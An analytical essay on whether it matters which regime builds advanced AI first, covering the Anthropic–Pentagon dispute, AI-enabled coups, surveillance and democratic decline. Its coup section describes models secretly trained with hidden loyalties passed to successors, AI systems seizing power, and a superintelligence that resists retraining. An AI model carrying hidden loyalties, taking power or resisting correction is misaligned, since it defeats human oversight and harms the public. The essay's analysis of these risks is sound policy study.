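Events in 2026 tested several of these checks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). It signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. That September, the department insisted on being free to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

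The department wanted those two restrictions dropped as well, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. According to Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive this designation.

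The government relied on two statutes, which meant Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

The California court blocked the broader ban in March and ruled against the government in August. The statute in that case covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and the court found that it did not apply to a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". The court also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

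The statute in the Washington case is wider, covering the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. It also concluded that the department acted because of the contract dispute, not to punish Anthropic for its public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, as the surrounding words in the statute do, and that the majority's reading lets the government exclude any contractor whose terms it dislikes.

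On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the ban on Claude in defence work still stands.

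It isn't obvious which side was defending democratic control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarises the department's position as being that the department, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. That is a reasonable view in a democracy, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. But a clause permitting "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does. If a president could rewrite or ignore the rules on surveillance, the same wording would permit much more.

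The ban also gave the government no control over Claude. The department stopped using a product it had wanted, and Anthropic kept its two restrictions. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic could survive that loss, since investors reportedly valued it at more than $900 billion by September, but a smaller company might have given in.

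The majority's interpretation of the statute could matter more than the ban itself. National Law Review points out that this interpretation could cover a software supplier that can cut off customers for not paying or send out updates. Almost every AI company can do both. If the ruling stands, a future autocratic government would start with a court-approved power to exclude suppliers.

The courts were also cautious about intervening in wartime. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ban while it heard the case, partly because the country was fighting Iran. It weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital technology. Such caution would give an autocrat good reason to keep the country in a state of emergency.

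Other signs were encouraging. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court. In an established autocracy, few people in those positions would dare to oppose the defence ministry in public. The government also obeyed the Washington court's timetable and argued its case in the ordinary way.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

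The government has also tried to gain influence over AI companies by agreement. On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI. The companies promised to assess their models' risks, monitor the models' abilities and behaviour internally, and allow outside review. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that signing was voluntary and that the accord seems to have no legal force.

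Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the government's head of personnel and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are members and that the group has 120 days to deliver its recommendations, which makes them due around the start of February 2027.

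So far the task force has little power of its own. Under its charter, it is to recommend improvements that agencies can make under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The published terms give it no power to enforce the accord. But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton wants the government to make sure companies keep their promises, and that the task force is considering compulsory incident reporting. After Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a State Department website during testing, Clayton said the government had immediately told the company to help those affected fix their systems. He didn't mention a legal order, and a company that could lose its largest customers and its export licences may comply without one.

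Many people who worry about AI safety want much of what Clayton is proposing. A government can't respond to an AI system that breaks into computers if nobody tells it. But incident reports, security inspections and model reviews also give the executive details of what each company has built and how it works. That information would be very useful to an executive that wanted to take control of those companies. The risk is greater when one office answers only to the president. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complains that the task force lacks authorisation from Congress. A statute could require the office to report to both parties in Congress and let companies challenge its demands in court.

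### How the Chinese party-state directs its companies

China's government has many of the same powers, without independent checks. Most of the country's leading AI developers are private companies, and the Communist Party does not run them day to day. But Party rules call for a branch in any company with at least three Party members, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations to assist state intelligence work. The police and regulators can question executives, stop a product or block a share sale, and the Party supervises the courts that would hear any complaint.

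The state also uses golden shares. In 2021 a fund connected to the internet regulator bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, one of China's biggest AI developers, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The American government's golden share in US Steel is formally similar, but US Steel can take a dispute over it to a judge who doesn't answer to the president.

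The Chinese Communist Party has great power over companies it does not own, including Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within two weeks, the authorities halted what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, that of Alibaba's finance affiliate, Ant Group. Ma largely disappeared from public view. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the following year, and Ma later gave up control of Ant.

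Leaving China is difficult too. Manus, an AI start-up, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it at the end of that year. China's commerce ministry responded by investigating whether the deal complied with its rules on exporting technology.

Party control has limits. Chinese companies still decide how to train their models and which products to sell, and officials depend on them for growth and for progress against the United States. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models surprised Western developers in early 2025, grew out of a hedge fund rather than a state plan. The crackdown that began with Ant hurt investment so much that the government later softened it, and Xi Jinping met Ma and other entrepreneurs in February 2025 to reassure them. The Party can stop a company more easily than it can direct what the company invents. If decisive AI systems arrived in China,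 though, the power to stop a company might be enough to control them, because the Party could forbid anyone to use them except on its terms.

An autocratic American government would probably control AI companies without nationalising them. The companies would keep their names, shareholders and research teams, but their executives would learn that they could refuse fewer government requests each year.

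### Could AI let a small group seize power?

Rulers need people who will carry out their orders, as well as laws. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and other senior officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. They formally controlled the army and the security services, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days.

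*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. The paper considers systems much more capable than today's, which surpass the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and can control robots that replace soldiers. It argues that such systems would make a coup easier in three ways, even in an established democracy.

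The first risk is that AI systems are made loyal to a leader. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and civil servants, and their designers make them obey one person, that person no longer needs to persuade people to carry out orders. This could happen without a conspiracy. A president's request that military systems obey the commander-in-chief would sound normal, and during a war people would be reluctant to argue about exceptions.

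Replacing people with AI systems could make a coup easier because fewer people would have to obey. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers to obey, and each is 90 percent likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Replacing 15 of them with AI systems that always obey raises the chance to 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Real officers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. A few refusals can lead others to refuse, and the belief that a coup has already succeeded can lead others to obey.

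The second is hidden loyalty. Someone who controls an AI company could have its systems trained to serve him secretly while appearing to serve everyone. If those systems helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and governments and armies could end up using models that had it. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try this, in which case the company would be taking control of the state.

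The third is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials might be able to use capabilities that nobody else had. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ operations per second of computing power by 2030. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Dividing the company's figure by the brain's gives between a million and ten billion simulated workers, compared with about 20 million people who work in research and development worldwide. Even a million would be a very large staff for one person. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, and the calculation assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as a brain does.

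In a country that is already autocratizing, the most relevant danger is that elected leaders will use AI to dismantle the checks on their own power. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) includes this among Davidson's scenarios. AI could find legal loopholes, identify opponents and do the work of officials who resign in protest. Autocratization usually takes years, partly because a leader has to replace uncooperative people a few at a time, and AI might make the process faster.

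### Safeguards, and what could go wrong with them

Davidson and colleagues recommend several safeguards. Developers should train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties or bypass security. Armed forces should buy AI systems from several independent suppliers and divide command of them so that no individual controls enough to stage a coup. Outside auditors should check both the training data and the finished model for hidden loyalties. In an experiment the paper cites, teams with access to the training data found a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model, while a team that could only ask the model questions did not. Companies should also protect their systems from their own senior executives, and share powerful capabilities with auditors, legislators and, where it is safe, the public.

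The paper admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that most people who might seize power are opportunists, so making a coup difficult would discourage many of them. It also argues that some safeguards are hard for one side to remove; for example, a government can't change the terms of a supplier's contract on its own.

The Anthropic dispute weakens that argument. The government stopped buying from Anthropic and made its contractors do the same, though it didn't change the company's terms. A restriction in one company's contract helps only if the government can't find another supplier who will leave it out. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may also threaten another safeguard, training models to refuse illegal orders. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulating it whatever the motive, a supplier who builds in refusals that the department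 hasn't approved could be a supply-chain risk. The majority's test doesn't obviously prevent the government from arguing that a model was dangerous because it obeyed the law, though the government would look foolish doing so. Congress could remove the problem by requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders, which would also stop suppliers from competing to drop the restriction.

It is hard to define what it means for an AI system to obey the law. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and the system has to act on somebody's interpretation. An executive can also change the law step by step. A system that refused to help with an illegal coup might still help a government that had first packed the courts and then legalised what it wanted to do.

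Another objection is that anyone who used AI to seize power might lose it to the AI. A commenter in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that a person attempting such a coup would have to trust the systems with enormous power and couldn't easily use other people to keep them in check. If the systems had goals of their own, the coup would give them a chance to take power themselves. This risk makes an attempted coup more dangerous, but it also gives a cautious autocrat a reason not to attempt one.

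The scenario may also be a long way off. Armies replace equipment slowly, and no robot can do everything a soldier does. Several companies have systems of similar quality, which makes exclusive access harder to obtain. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to stage a coup, so their paper can't give a probability. The case for acting early is that most of the safeguards require few resources and are sensible regardless of the risk of a coup, and that a government is more likely to accept limits on its power before it has the means to abuse it.

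### What happened to two nuclear arsenals

South Africa's rulers dismantled their nuclear weapons before handing over power, while the Soviet Union's passed to a successor state when the regime ended.

South Africa's white-minority government secretly built six atomic bombs. F. W. de Klerk decided to give them up soon after he became president in 1989. Workers had dismantled them by about mid-1991 and also destroyed most of the design documents. De Klerk told the public only in March 1993, a year before the first election in which all South Africans could vote. Nelson Mandela's government therefore inherited around 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium but no bombs.

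De Klerk said the bombs had lost their purpose because the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola. Giving them up also helped to end the country's isolation. Some observers suspect he also wanted to keep them from a black-majority government. He was able to give up the bombs because the state owned the whole programme, relatively few people worked on it, and he had several years before he left office.

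The Soviet Union had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads when it broke up in December 1991. Most were in Russia, but thousands were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined, but Moscow controlled the launch codes and Russian factories serviced the warheads. Ukraine had skilled missile engineers and might eventually have taken full control. Instead, it chose to send the weapons to Russia by 1996 in return for reactor fuel, American money and promises to respect its borders. Russia broke its promise in 2014. Control of the weapons had gone to the government that ran the command system and maintained the warheads, even though they were in another country.

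The Soviet arsenal passed to a Russia that held competitive elections. Having these weapons didn't stop Russia from becoming an autocracy over the next two decades, and nobody had to seize them because they already belonged to the state. If the United States built decisive AI systems as a democracy and then became an autocracy, the new regime could gain control of them in the same way.

### Why AI would be harder to give up

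De Klerk's solution of dismantling the bombs would be difficult to copy for AI, because a company that deletes a model can't easily prove that no copy exists. Its researchers would still know how they built it, and competitors might have something similar within months. An American government that feared its successor would have to persuade or force several companies to delete their models, and then hope that China did the same.

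Private ownership makes this even less likely. De Klerk gave up six bombs that earned no money, whereas American developers would be giving up the products on which their entire value depends, and a government that forced them to would owe them compensation. Every later government would also have reasons to resume development, since AI is useful for medicine, business and war as well as for keeping power.

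AI's need for compute makes it more like the Soviet arsenal, which also depended on physical upkeep. A warhead can go years between services, but a frontier model needs chips and electricity whenever it runs. Someone who escaped abroad with a copy of the weights could do little with them without a large data centre. In the short run, this favours the government of the country where the data centres are, because its police can enter them. Over several years, it also gives some influence to the countries that supply new chips.

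AI has no good equivalent of Moscow's nuclear launch codes. A government without the codes would have needed a long time to get a warhead working, but one that has a model's weights and enough compute can often remove the model's restrictions by training it a little further. Elected leaders could make it harder for their successors to take control of the AI by dividing authority over the data centres and requiring several people to approve changes to the most capable models. But those arrangements depend on people who will refuse to break them, and a new ruler would try to replace those people first.

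## Does it matter which kind of regime builds advanced AI first?

Which kind of regime builds advanced AI first does matter, but probably less than the argument for haste implies. That argument depends on a democracy with advanced AI remaining a democracy, and AI could remove some of the reasons why rulers have shared power with ordinary people. It also depends on a democracy using AI much better than an autocracy would, which is more plausible in its treatment of its own citizens than of everyone else.

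### Why rulers shared power

States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common among them for only about the last 200. Several ancient Greek cities were close to being democracies for a couple of centuries, but did not stay that way. Some people conclude from this history that modern democracy will fade too.

The historical record alone is weak evidence of how long democracy will last. Some trends died out after 200 years, as witch-hunting did in Europe, while Christianity and Islam have lasted much longer, and nobody has counted how often each happens. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a rule that something that has lasted *t* years has a *t* ÷ (*t* + *y*) chance of lasting at least another *y* years, provided nothing suggests that we are seeing it unusually early or late in its life. If democracy has lasted 200 years, its chance of lasting at least another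 20 would be 200 ÷ 220, or 91 percent. Anyone who expects it to end sooner needs a reason to think that conditions are changing.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have a theory of democratization that suggests one. Elites lose from democracy because poorer voters tend to want redistribution. An elite facing unrest can promise better treatment, but a crowd has little reason to believe a promise that the elite can break once everyone has gone home. The vote is harder to take back. Elites therefore concede it when redistribution would cost them less than repression. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform of 1832, reportedly said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution", according to von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*

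On this theory, industrialisation helped democracy and full automation would hurt it.

| | Industrialisation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Factories are harder to divide up than land, and owners can invest elsewhere | Most income comes from owning AI, so voters want more redistribution |
| Work | Employers need educated workers, who can strike | AI does the work, so strikes achieve nothing |
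| War | States need mass armies | States need drones and a few specialists |
| Protest | Crowds gather easily in cities | Machines make it cheaper to watch and disperse crowds |

Suppose voters in a democracy would take 20 percent of the elite's income, while repression would cost the elite 30 percent. The elite keeps more of its income by conceding democracy. If automation raises the share voters would take to 50 percent and lowers the cost of repression to 5 percent, the elite keeps more by ending democracy.

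Von Knebel reviewed the research on why democracies arose and lasted, then asked how AI would affect each cause. He puts less weight on elites' fear of revolt than Acemoglu and Robinson do, partly because well-armed populations are no more likely to live in democracies. He puts more weight on war, because governments needed large armies and the taxes to pay for them, and most European countries adopted universal suffrage around major wars. He sees two likely paths to autocracy. Inequality could rise while elites stop needing workers, or rulers could automate their armies and stop needing soldiers. He also expects AI to help autocrats process information, a major weakness of Soviet planning.

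His paper does not estimate how likely either path is, and he warns that the historical samples are small and full of confounding factors. He also largely sets aside a country's past experience of political pluralism and whether its neighbours are democracies. Those factors might be what protects an old democracy such as the United States.

The theory also explains why elites grant democracy better than why they keep it. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and union membership has fallen from about a third of workers in the 1950s to about a tenth, yet Americans kept the vote. Norway and the Gulf monarchies all became rich from oil, which needs few workers, but Norway remained a democracy and the monarchies remained autocracies. The order of events seems to matter, since Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

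Norway's experience is reassuring for a healthy democracy but less so for one in decline. Von Knebel cites research by Boese and colleagues finding that economic development makes autocratization less likely to begin but gives no protection once it has started. AI could therefore make the United States much richer without making it any safer from autocracy.

Automation will also take time, and people will still have votes while it happens. They could tax AI companies or demand shares in them, much as Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. AI might also help them govern themselves better. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) also predicts opportunities to improve representation and public services. But new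 institutions can be slow to arrive. Printing helped spread the arguments behind Europe's wars of religion, and the last major one ended almost two centuries after Gutenberg printed his Bible.

The automation argument is good evidence that AI could raise the yearly risk to democracy over several decades, but it doesn't show that democracy will end.

### Would superintelligence end democracy by default?

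Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. Some people who work on AI safety think it would end liberal democracy by default, even if it did exactly what its owner wanted. Liberal democracy relies on nobody being able to defeat everyone else. Suppose an American defence research agency built a superintelligence that could defeat the army, and the head of the project refused to give it up. Neither the president nor Congress could force him to, and democracy would last only as long as he allowed it.

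This might not happen if AI progressed slowly under many owners, with each new generation too weak to overpower all the copies of the last. It also might not happen if developers trained the system to protect democracy and refuse any order that violated civil liberties. But such a system might also have to resist retraining, and then nobody could correct any mistake its designers had made about what democracy means.

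The "by default" claim depends on a sudden jump in AI ability that leaves one person in charge. Several American companies now have similar systems, and Chinese developers are months behind. The head of a project also needs staff, electricity and new chips, all of which others can withhold. If progress stays gradual, courts and legislatures will have chances to respond.

However, the reply that AI will be too weak to threaten American democracy doesn't much help people who favour haste, because if AI is that weak, it also matters less whether China gets it first. Their argument depends on AI systems being decisive, and the more decisive the systems are, the more valuable it is for a democracy to control them first, but the less likely that democracy is to survive having them.

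### Does AI already help autocrats more?

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues in Nepali Times that AI may make closed political systems more stable than open ones. About 20 years ago he drew a "J-curve" of countries' stability against their openness. Closed autocracies and mature democracies were stable, and countries in between were the least stable. He thinks the early internet favoured open societies by connecting citizens, while AI favours whoever controls the most data and the best models. Both very closed and very open countries would become more fragile at first, but closed ones would later become more stable than open ones.

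Bremmer describes a scenario and offers no data that separate AI's effect from other causes. He mentions Hungary and Türkiye as countries where politics has become more closed, but their leaders took over courts and newspapers largely without AI. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common assumption that AI benefits autocracies more than democracies.

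In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian give a more specific reason for doubt. Any system that predicts who will cause trouble needs a threshold for calling someone risky. A low threshold catches many innocent people and causes anger, while a high one misses real opponents.

Real opponents are also rare. Suppose ten people in a million pose a real threat and a system classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It will catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 of the people it flags will be a threat.

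Anastasopoulos and Lian's conclusion that no amount of computing power can solve this problem seems too strong. If the police gave everyone flagged a second test, equally accurate but with unrelated errors, about 100 innocent people would still be flagged. A third test would leave about one. In practice more would remain, because the tests would use much of the same data and so make some of the same errors. But AI makes it easy to repeat checks, and a government willing to punish thousands of innocent people doesn't need accurate tests.

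Their other points are stronger. People learn which behaviour attracts attention and avoid it, so past data become less useful for identifying future opponents. Local officials also alter the numbers they report in order to please their superiors. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. The system did what those officials wanted, but the public learned that a supposedly medical measure was being used for political ends.

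Iran's government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. AI did not prevent the uprising, but the regime survived because enough armed men obeyed orders to shoot protesters. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that a regime that can see its opponents still needs people to enforce obedience, and those people can refuse.

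AI is more useful to police once they know what they are looking for. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a Russian pensioner whom police identified from surveillance footage after he wrote "No to War" on buildings. He received three years of restricted freedom. Cases like this can frighten many other people into silence. But Lopez's *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law* found that Chinese models would write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian, which suggests that the models can't yet police minority languages well.

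Autocrats also want AI to watch or replace their own officials. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it was watching. Gunitsky argues that rulers who use AI this way come to depend on a few engineers, whose work they can't judge and who could delay a warning at the wrong moment. Most autocracies would also have to rent frontier systems from abroad, which would give the supplier's government some power over them.

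Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that would-be autocrats in a declining democracy could use AI to find officials who delay orders, leak or refuse to cooperate, unless new laws protect those officials. Established autocracies have already removed most such people, so this use of AI could do more to turn a democracy into an autocracy than to strengthen an existing one.

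Today's AI therefore seems to help autocrats identify and frighten individual opponents, but it hasn't made their regimes secure. All this evidence comes from systems far weaker than the decisive ones at issue, and an autocrat with an army of obedient robots would no longer depend on enforcers who might refuse orders.

### Six systems in six countries

If democracies used AI the same way autocracies do, it would matter less which of them built advanced AI first. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems to see whether the features that enable authoritarian practices differ by regime. They expected large differences. They traced each system through ten stages, from original idea to current use, drawing on audits, procurement notices, leaked material and investigative reporting.

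| System | Where | Purpose | What the researchers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Track number plates | Police often give reasons for searches too vague to audit |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Find suspects | Operators have wide discretion and little specific regulation |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detect welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often; the city scrapped it |
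| Lavender | Israel, in Gaza | Recommend military targets | About 10 percent identification errors; analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each check |
| IJOP | Xinjiang, China | Police the population | Explicitly targets Uyghurs; simple rules determine whom to detain |
| Sfera | Moscow | Take metro payments by face | Led to the detention of 141 people over protests by 2022 |

The study found no clear pattern by regime. Both democracies and autocracies connected large databases, exempted security agencies from rules, and relied on human checks that users ignored. It also found that a system can be dangerous without being advanced. The Xinjiang platform used sophisticated cameras but fairly crude rules to decide whom to detain.

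Regime type could still matter despite these findings. The researchers chose systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, so they were likely to find features that help with repression. They postponed studying features that prevent abuse, although those are where a democracy ought to differ. Six cases are also too few to estimate how often anything happens.

Their own results give some evidence that democracies correct mistakes more often. Amsterdam's was the only system that officials formally dismantled, after audits showed it was biased. Outside researchers also evaluated the British vans. The systems in Xinjiang and Moscow were still expanding. But Flock Safety's cameras were spreading too, and the deadliest of the six systems belonged to an electoral democracy that used it on people who could not vote in it.

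### Could AI make a regime permanent?

Which regime builds advanced AI first matters most if its rule becomes permanent. Autocracies have usually ended because insiders turned on the ruler, the public rebelled, a foreign army won or a leader's death split the elite. Advanced AI could make all of these less likely. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, and that a ruler could replace loyal supporters with AI. A ruler might also leave instructions for AI systems to carry out after his death.

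AI could make an autocracy last much longer. As a rough illustration, if China has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a democracy, the average wait is 100 years. If AI cuts that chance to 0.1 percent, the average wait is 1,000 years. AI could prolong an American autocracy in the same way. Past recoveries of democracy have depended on elections, protest and officials who resisted, so the historical recovery rate would be a poor guide if AI made all of those ineffective.

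Even a democracy could lock in something terrible. If Americans had made their laws permanent in 1800, slavery would have been permanent too, and most adults would never have gained the vote. So a democracy building decisive AI first is a much better outcome if it leaves later generations free to change its laws.

Complete lock-in would be difficult because chips wear out, engineers may betray a ruler, and rivals may develop AI of their own. But a regime could do great harm by lasting a century longer than it otherwise would have.

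### An American lead or a Chinese one?

Suppose that advanced AI leaves both countries' regimes roughly as they are. There are then good reasons to prefer that the United States leads.

Americans can sue their government, publish attacks on the president and vote against his party, while Chinese citizens have much less protection from their government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He wants new laws to prevent this, perhaps even a constitutional amendment. A Chinese executive could not safely campaign to limit the Communist Party's power in this way.

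Open debate also helps a society discover that it is wrong. Campaigners against slavery and for votes for women began as unpopular minorities, and a government that silences such minorities will miss what the next such movement could teach it. This argument is about regimes, not Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is a liberal democracy.

Autocracies can also persist with disastrous policies because people are afraid to report failure. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. A superintelligent adviser might tell the leadership the truth, but only if it had accurate data and the leaders wanted to hear it.

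The AI safety argument for a democracy building advanced AI first is weaker. Western researchers have done most of the work on preventing AI systems from acting against people's wishes, though this partly reflects where the leading developers are. An American lead would also probably be longer than a Chinese one, leaving more time for testing, but American companies wouldn't have to use the time that way. China's government could order all its developers to slow down at once.

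There is also good reason to doubt that an American lead would be much better. American democracy has declined recently, and the United States may be less democratic when it builds advanced AI than people assume when they make this comparison. If it becomes an autocracy, most of the advantages above disappear.

About 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States and cannot vote there. America helped turn West Germany and Japan into democracies after 1945, but it also helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) reports that the United States has recently used AI to find and arrest undocumented immigrants and in its war against Iran. Amodei favours using AI to weaken autocracies from within. That may be justified, but it gives the people living under those autocracies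 no say over how America does it.

One reply is that America is more open to outsiders. It naturalised more than 800,000 people in 2024, while China's 2020 census counted fewer than 20,000 naturalised citizens in total. A government has more reason to care about foreigners when many of them become voters. But American immigration policy has become much more hostile since 2024, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this argument.

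If advanced AI gave one person almost unlimited power, that person's character might matter more than the country's constitution. A secure and fairly kind ruler might see little reason to repress anyone, though rulers who feel secure have not reliably become gentler. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948 and still punishes minor dissent severely. The kind of regime still matters because democracies are better at preventing one person from gaining such power.

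Some dangers are the same whichever kind of regime leads in AI. If nobody can control a powerful AI system, the kind of regime that built it makes little difference to the outcome. A country that fears permanent defeat might also attack its rival's data centres, whether the United States or China is ahead.

An American lead is therefore better than a Chinese one, especially for people who live in democracies, but this advantage depends heavily on whether the United States remains a democracy.

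### One builder or several?

The claim that it is better for America to have advanced AI first is different from the claim that it is better for China not to be the only country with it. Most of the arguments about repression support the second claim at least as strongly as the first. If either country alone had decisive AI, nobody could restrain that country, so someone whose main fear is concentrated power might prefer both to have similar systems.

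Several AI builders can check each other's power only where they compete, whether between countries or within one. A strong America might stop China from dominating Japan, but it would do little for a dissident in Beijing. Protecting people inside a country requires dividing power within it, with several AI companies, working courts and armed forces that don't rely on a single supplier.

Competition between elites inside a country can also have mixed effects on how divided the public is. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which elites need majority support for their policies and AI makes persuasion cheaper. A single elite tends to divide the public, because a divided public is easier to shift later. A competing elite can reverse this, since each side may want to unite people behind its position so that its rival has more trouble shifting them. The overall effect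 of having two elites is uncertain, and the model uses no data on real voters.

Having several builders also creates more opportunities for accidents. If five builders each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 10 percent. If they race each other, each builder's chance of causing one may rise too.

The regime a model is built under doesn't fully determine who benefits from it either. Bremmer describes Taiwanese engineers and activists who are trying to keep advanced AI under civic control by adapting a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which they can do because DeepSeek released it openly. The original model reflects Chinese censorship, and open release also helps criminals and hostile states. But in this case, a company in an autocracy has given citizens of a democracy more control over AI than many American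 companies do.

The first builder's regime would matter a great deal if advanced AI gave that builder enough power to stop everyone else from building it. If the leading builders stayed within months of each other, the number of builders and the limits on each could matter more than who was first.

### How much of the advantage survives?

To estimate this, we can score advanced AI as 1 if a democracy controls it and 0 if an autocracy does. This assumes that an autocratic America would be no better than today's China, and that a democratic China would be as good as a democratic America. Let *p* be the chance that the United States, if it builds decisive AI as a democracy, is a democracy 20 years later. Let *q* be the chance that China, if it builds decisive AI as an autocracy, is a democracy 20 years later. The advantage of America building first is then *p* − *q*. The argument for haste in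 effect assumes that *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, which makes the advantage 1, so *p* − *q* is also the share of that assumed advantage that remains once we account for regime change.

The yearly rates estimated earlier provide a starting point: about 3 percent for a breakdown in the United States, 7.5 percent for a recovery afterwards and 1 percent for a transition to democracy in China. If *P* is the chance that the United States is a democracy this year, next year's chance is

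*P* × (1 − breakdown rate) + (1 − *P*) × recovery rate.

Repeating this 20 times gives *p*. The changes to the rates below are assumptions, because nobody has measured how advanced AI would affect them.

| Assumed effect of AI | US breakdown rate | US recovery rate | *p* | *q* | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves US breakdown rate | 1.5% | 7.5% | 86% | 18% | 68% |
| No effect | 3% | 7.5% | 75% | 18% | 56% |
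| Doubles US breakdown rate; halves US recovery and China's chance of democratizing | 6% | 3.75% | 46% | 10% | 37% |
| Doubles US breakdown rate; makes every autocracy permanent | 6% | 0% | 29% | 0% | 29% |

The results depend heavily on the present risk to American democracy. If the breakdown rate is 1 percent before AI has any effect, about two-thirds of the advantage remains in each of the last two rows. If it is 7 percent, those shares fall to 13 percent and 5 percent. A risk that nobody could control the AI would reduce every figure further. For example, a 10 percent risk in both countries would lower the 37 percent figure to 33 percent.

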